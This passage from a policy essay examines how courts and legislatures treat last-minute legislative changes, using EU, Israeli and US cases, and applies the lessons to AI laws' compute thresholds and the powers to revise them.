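| A study for Polish hauliers | It called its own estimate preliminary and rough |
| Studies that governments had supplied | Lawmakers did not show how they had used them |

The judges upheld another late addition to the same law, a four-day wait before a foreign lorry could start another round of domestic deliveries in the same country. This was not in the proposal either, but the Commission had considered and rejected a waiting period in its impact assessment. The judges accepted that lawmakers had enough information to disagree. The two results fit the distinction between examined and unexamined late provisions.

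According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The Court broadly confirms the validity of the Mobility Package* (2024), the judges annulled only the return duty and dismissed the rest of the case. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not reverse annulment of provision on return of vehicles* reports that in January 2025 the Commission had no plans to reinstate the duty. A study it had commissioned on the duty's effects came out in February 2021, seven months after lawmakers adopted the law.

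The AI Act's compute threshold looks more like the lorry duty than the waiting period, because no assessment had considered it. It would still be harder to challenge than the lorry duty, because the act provides ways to correct the threshold, which makes the burden less rigid. The deadline for governments to challenge the act directly also passed in 2024, although a company could still raise the point when contesting a later decision made against that company. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which went ahead without an impact assessment, would face the same questions about evidence.

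This test probably works better against duties added late in the process than against late exemptions. A haulier can point to the cost of driving an empty lorry home. If lawmakers had exempted a class of AI products overnight, companies would have had nothing to complain about, and the people affected by those products would have needed a different legal argument, perhaps one based on fundamental rights.

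### Israel's third-apartment tax

Israel's Supreme Court has gone further and examined the parliamentary debate itself. In late 2016 the government proposed a tax on people who owned three or more apartments as part of the Arrangements Law, an omnibus bill that accompanies the budget. The Knesset's Finance Committee discussed the tax for two and a half hours in November and approved it on 15 December in a session that lasted about eight hours and ran into the night. Members received the revised text only as the debate on it began. The committee's legal adviser objected, and opposition members walked out. The Knesset's legal adviser then warned of a serious defect, and the Speaker asked the committee's chair to consider meeting again, but the chair did not reconvene the committee.

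The court struck the tax down by four votes to one in August 2017. Versa's English summary, *Quintinsky v. Knesset* (2017), sets out the test. Judges step in only when a defect "goes to the heart" of the legislative process. One such defect is denying members any real chance to form even a very limited position on the bill. Judges consider how long the debate was relative to the bill's length and complexity, how much time members had with the text, what facts they received and whether the discussion affected the wording. Members who had a fair chance to form a position and didn't use it cannot complain that they were denied one.

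The court cancelled the tax but let the Knesset restart from the Finance Committee stage, where the process had gone wrong. The Knesset's lawyer had asked for a warning instead, but the majority refused because the court had already given several. The finance minister announced the next day that he would bring the tax back (Harkov, 2017, *Kahlon to re-legislate third apartment tax after High Court blow*).

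*Quantinsky v. the Knesset in the Matter of the Third Apartment Tax*, an Israeli journal article, calls this the first case to invalidate a law because of defects in its legislative process. I-CONnect's *In Wake of Controversial Enactment Process of Trump's Tax Bill* compares the Israeli tax with the tax law that Congress rushed through later that year, and asks whether courts should restrain such bills. American courts could not have struck down that law on the grounds the Israeli court used. The table shows how each court would probably treat a bill whose compute threshold changed from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ on the last night.

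| Court | What judges ask | Remedy | The changed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | Did the presiding officers and the president sign this text? | None, if they did | Stands |
| EU Court of Justice | Did lawmakers have enough information to judge whether the burden was proportionate? | Annul the provision | At risk, unless lawmakers can produce their evidence |
| Israel's Supreme Court | Did members have a minimal chance to form a position? | Annul the provision and return to the stage that went wrong | Stands if members had time to discuss it, even without expert advice |

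### The separation-of-powers objection

Justice Meni Mazuz, who dissented in the Israeli case, thought that the court had taken over part of the Knesset's job. In his view, judges should protect the rules of the game, such as each member's right to vote, and leave the quality of debate to politicians. The tax had been public for more than four months by the time the committee approved it, and the court had upheld earlier laws with worse defects. He also wrote that courts in the United States, England, Canada and Germany do not review legislative procedure as such. (The German order on the heating law came six years later.)

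His objection is strong, because nobody can say exactly how many hours of debate a tax deserves, and judges who have to decide will be tempted to find more defects in laws they dislike. Justice Noam Sohlberg, who wrote for the majority, replied that the Israeli government controls a majority in the Knesset, so a court that never intervenes leaves members unprotected from ministers. That reply is weaker in the United States, where the president's party often lacks a majority in one or both chambers.

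The EU test avoids some of this difficulty because judges can check whether a study covers a provision without deciding whether the debate was good enough. But lawmakers could satisfy the test with a thick file that nobody had read. The Israeli judges would at least ask whether members had enough time to read it.

Both courts acted after the law was in place. The Israeli decision came within eight months, but the lorry duty remained law for more than four years. An AI developer could build and retire several generations of models while waiting that long for a judgment.

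### Four words in a satellite television bill

Legislators can also correct their own mistakes. In 2000, Congress corrected a late change to copyright law that few of its members had noticed.

Under US copyright law, musicians who sign their rights over to a record company can take them back after 35 years, unless the recording is a "work made for hire", in which case the law treats the company as the author. A commissioned work qualifies only if both sides agree in writing and the work belongs to a category listed in the Copyright Act. In 1999 the list included atlases and translations but not sound recordings. Record companies still called recordings works made for hire in their contracts. According to Jeweler's report for Congress, *The "Work Made for Hire and Copyright Corrections Act of 2000"* (2001), the Copyright Office registered them as such without checking whether they qualified.

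That November, a few days before congressional staff finished a conference agreement on satellite television, two of them suggested adding the words "as a sound recording" to the list. Howard Coble, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on copyright, recounted this in the House Judiciary Committee's *United States Copyright Office and Sound Recordings as Work Made for Hire* (2000). He said that the whole conference staff had discussed the words, that nobody had objected and that staff had consulted Marybeth Peters, the head of the Copyright Office. The words went into a part of the bill headed "Technical Amendments". Chaitovitz, in the Billboard magazine article *C'right Change Spells Trouble For Artists*, says that record companies had asked for them.

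Leaders then put the satellite agreement into the year-end spending package. On 18 November a union official phoned Howard Berman, the subcommittee's leading Democrat, to warn him about the change, and faxed him a lawyer's letter. The House was already debating the package and voted half an hour after the fax arrived. Under the rules for conference reports, nobody could amend the text. The president signed the package on 29 November.

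Coble at first thought the critics were overreacting, since the words seemed only to confirm what the industry already did. But musicians kept objecting, and his subcommittee held a hearing on 25 May 2000, where the witnesses included the singer Sheryl Crow. Peters testified that she too had thought the change reflected existing practice, but that the issues had turned out to be "far from simple and straightforward".

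Berman had known about the change before the vote but now called it a mistake. Judges and scholars had disagreed about whether recordings could qualify, and he argued that an amendment cannot be technical if it takes one side in a reasonable dispute about what the law means. This is a good test for any late change that sponsors call a clarification, including a new definition of "training" in an AI bill.

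He also pointed out that the critics had been somewhat inconsistent. Earlier in 1999, celebrities had asked him to stop strangers from registering their names as web addresses. He added a provision for this to a related bill through an amendment on the House floor, and doubted that even five members knew what was happening. The artists' representatives did not complain about that procedure.

Representatives of the record companies and the artists then negotiated a joint solution. MMF US's *RIAA And Industry Artists Reach Mutual Agreement On Work-For-Hire Issues* quotes the head of the record companies' association saying that they "did not intend to change the law". The House Judiciary Committee reported a repeal bill on 18 September, according to the Congressional Record's *Copyrights* (2000). The House took it up under suspension of the rules, and it became law on 27 October, 11 months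 after the original change.

If Congress had only deleted the four words, a judge might have concluded that it wanted to exclude recordings from the list. In the *Work Made For Hire and Copyright Corrections Act of 2000* (2000), the U.S. Congress therefore struck the phrase and, as Jeweler explains, also instructed courts to give no legal significance to either the addition or the deletion and to read the law as if Congress had passed neither. This restored the arguments that musicians and record companies had before November 1999 and left the original question open.

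### What made the repeal possible

Congress had time to hold a hearing and wait for a settlement before anyone lost a recording, because the first musicians could not reclaim their rights under the 35-year rule until 2013. It also helped that the people affected were easy to identify, had unions and lawyers, and could get a famous singer to testify.

The record companies' position mattered at least as much. They had described the change as technical, so they could hardly argue that losing it would cost them a lot of money. If they had fought for it, they would have had the advantage, because a clause that has become law is the status quo in Romer and Rosenthal's sense. Its supporters no longer need a majority. They can keep it by blocking a repeal in either chamber or persuading the president to veto the repeal.

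An AI provision could easily lack all of these conditions. Suppose a late clause exempts the makers of tenant-screening software from a duty to test for bias. The clause takes effect at once, the companies defend it openly, and rejected applicants do not know it exists. Repeal would be much less likely, even if the clause was just as badly prepared.

### Delays, expiry dates and reviews

A legislature can build in some of that time by delaying the date a law applies, which lets people find mistakes before anyone has to comply. The delay helps most when someone is assigned to look for mistakes and there is a realistic chance of passing a correction, which took two years in Colorado.

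A sunset clause makes a provision expire on a set date, so its supporters have to win another vote to keep it, rather than its opponents having to win a vote to repeal it. The June 2026 draft of the federal AI bill limited its preemption of state laws to three years, so companies that wanted to keep the preemption would have had to return to Congress and defend it. The July version has no such limit, so states that want the preemption to end would have to persuade Congress to repeal it.

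Expiry dates also create new deadlines, and legislators tend to add riders to bills that must pass by a deadline. The Cybersecurity Act of 2015 set its rules for sharing information about cyberattacks to expire after ten years, and they lapsed on 30 September 2025. The expiry date was intended to make Congress reconsider the rules, but Congress revived them in November as one item in the must-pass bill that ended a government shutdown.

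A review clause requires officials to report on how a law is working, but the law stays in force whatever they find. A 2008 amendment to the EU's firearms rules required the Commission to report by 28 July 2015. The Commission published its evaluation almost four months late, on the same day as its proposal for stricter rules, so nobody outside the Commission could use the evaluation to influence the proposal. The evaluation still proved useful four years later, when it was part of the evidence that led a court to uphold the resulting directive.

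### When a good threshold goes out of date

A legal threshold can become a poor one even after experts have examined it carefully. The 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53 had received more scrutiny than most, through the hearings on SB 1047 and the expert report that followed. Little more than a year after SB 53 became law, Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* showed that most of the company's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, were below it.

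The main reason is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Suppose that each year they need only a third as much as the year before. A model that took 10²⁶ operations at the start would then take

10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ

after t years. That is 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. In a little over two years, a company could match the original model while staying below a threshold ten times lower. If developers needed only a sixth as much each year, this would take less than 16 months.

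Computing also gets cheaper and companies spend more on it, so the number of models above a fixed threshold grows. This is why forecasts show dozens of models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. A threshold can therefore cover models that are no longer unusual while missing highly capable ones trained with less compute. Moving the threshold in either direction fixes one problem and worsens the other, which is a strong argument for also testing directly what a model can do.

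A five-day review in 2025 would probably not have caught this, because reviewers could not have known what companies had not yet built or had chosen not to publish. But they could have warned that the number would become outdated and asked who would be able to change it.

### Who may change the number

Existing laws and bills differ in how far they let officials change definitions and thresholds. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them. The FRONTIER Act would apparently let officials raise the federal threshold but not lower it, while the EU's AI Act lets the Commission move its threshold in either direction.

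Giving officials this power makes a law easier to correct, but it also creates another route for changes that nobody has examined. In the EU, when the Commission adopts a new threshold, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object, which either can extend by another three, but they cannot amend it. The Parliament needs an absolute majority of its members to object, so 361 members would have to vote against what may look like a small technical update. If neither institution acts, the new threshold takes effect without a vote. The Commission would usually publish a draft for comment first, but few people outside the industry are likely to read it.

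American agencies generally face stricter procedural rules than Congress. If Congress gave the Commerce Department the power to change a threshold, the department would normally have to publish its proposal, invite comments and explain its decision, and a court could strike down a change that ignored serious objections. Congress could make the same change in a last-minute amendment without meeting any of these requirements. Agencies can skip the comment period when they have "good cause", such as an emergency, and Congress can exempt them from it by law.

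The wording of the power can give officials more discretion than its title suggests. A clause that lets them "update the threshold" covers one number, but one that lets them "update the method of calculation" could allow them to leave out reinforcement learning, for example, which would put the model with 150 billion parameters back below 10²⁵.

Lawmakers can limit these risks when they draft the power to change thresholds. They could let officials move a threshold by no more than a factor of ten, require them to publish a list of the companies that each change would add or remove, and make urgent changes expire after six months unless the legislature confirms them. The factor of ten would also need checking, because if the threshold had to triple each year, it would reach that limit in just over two years.
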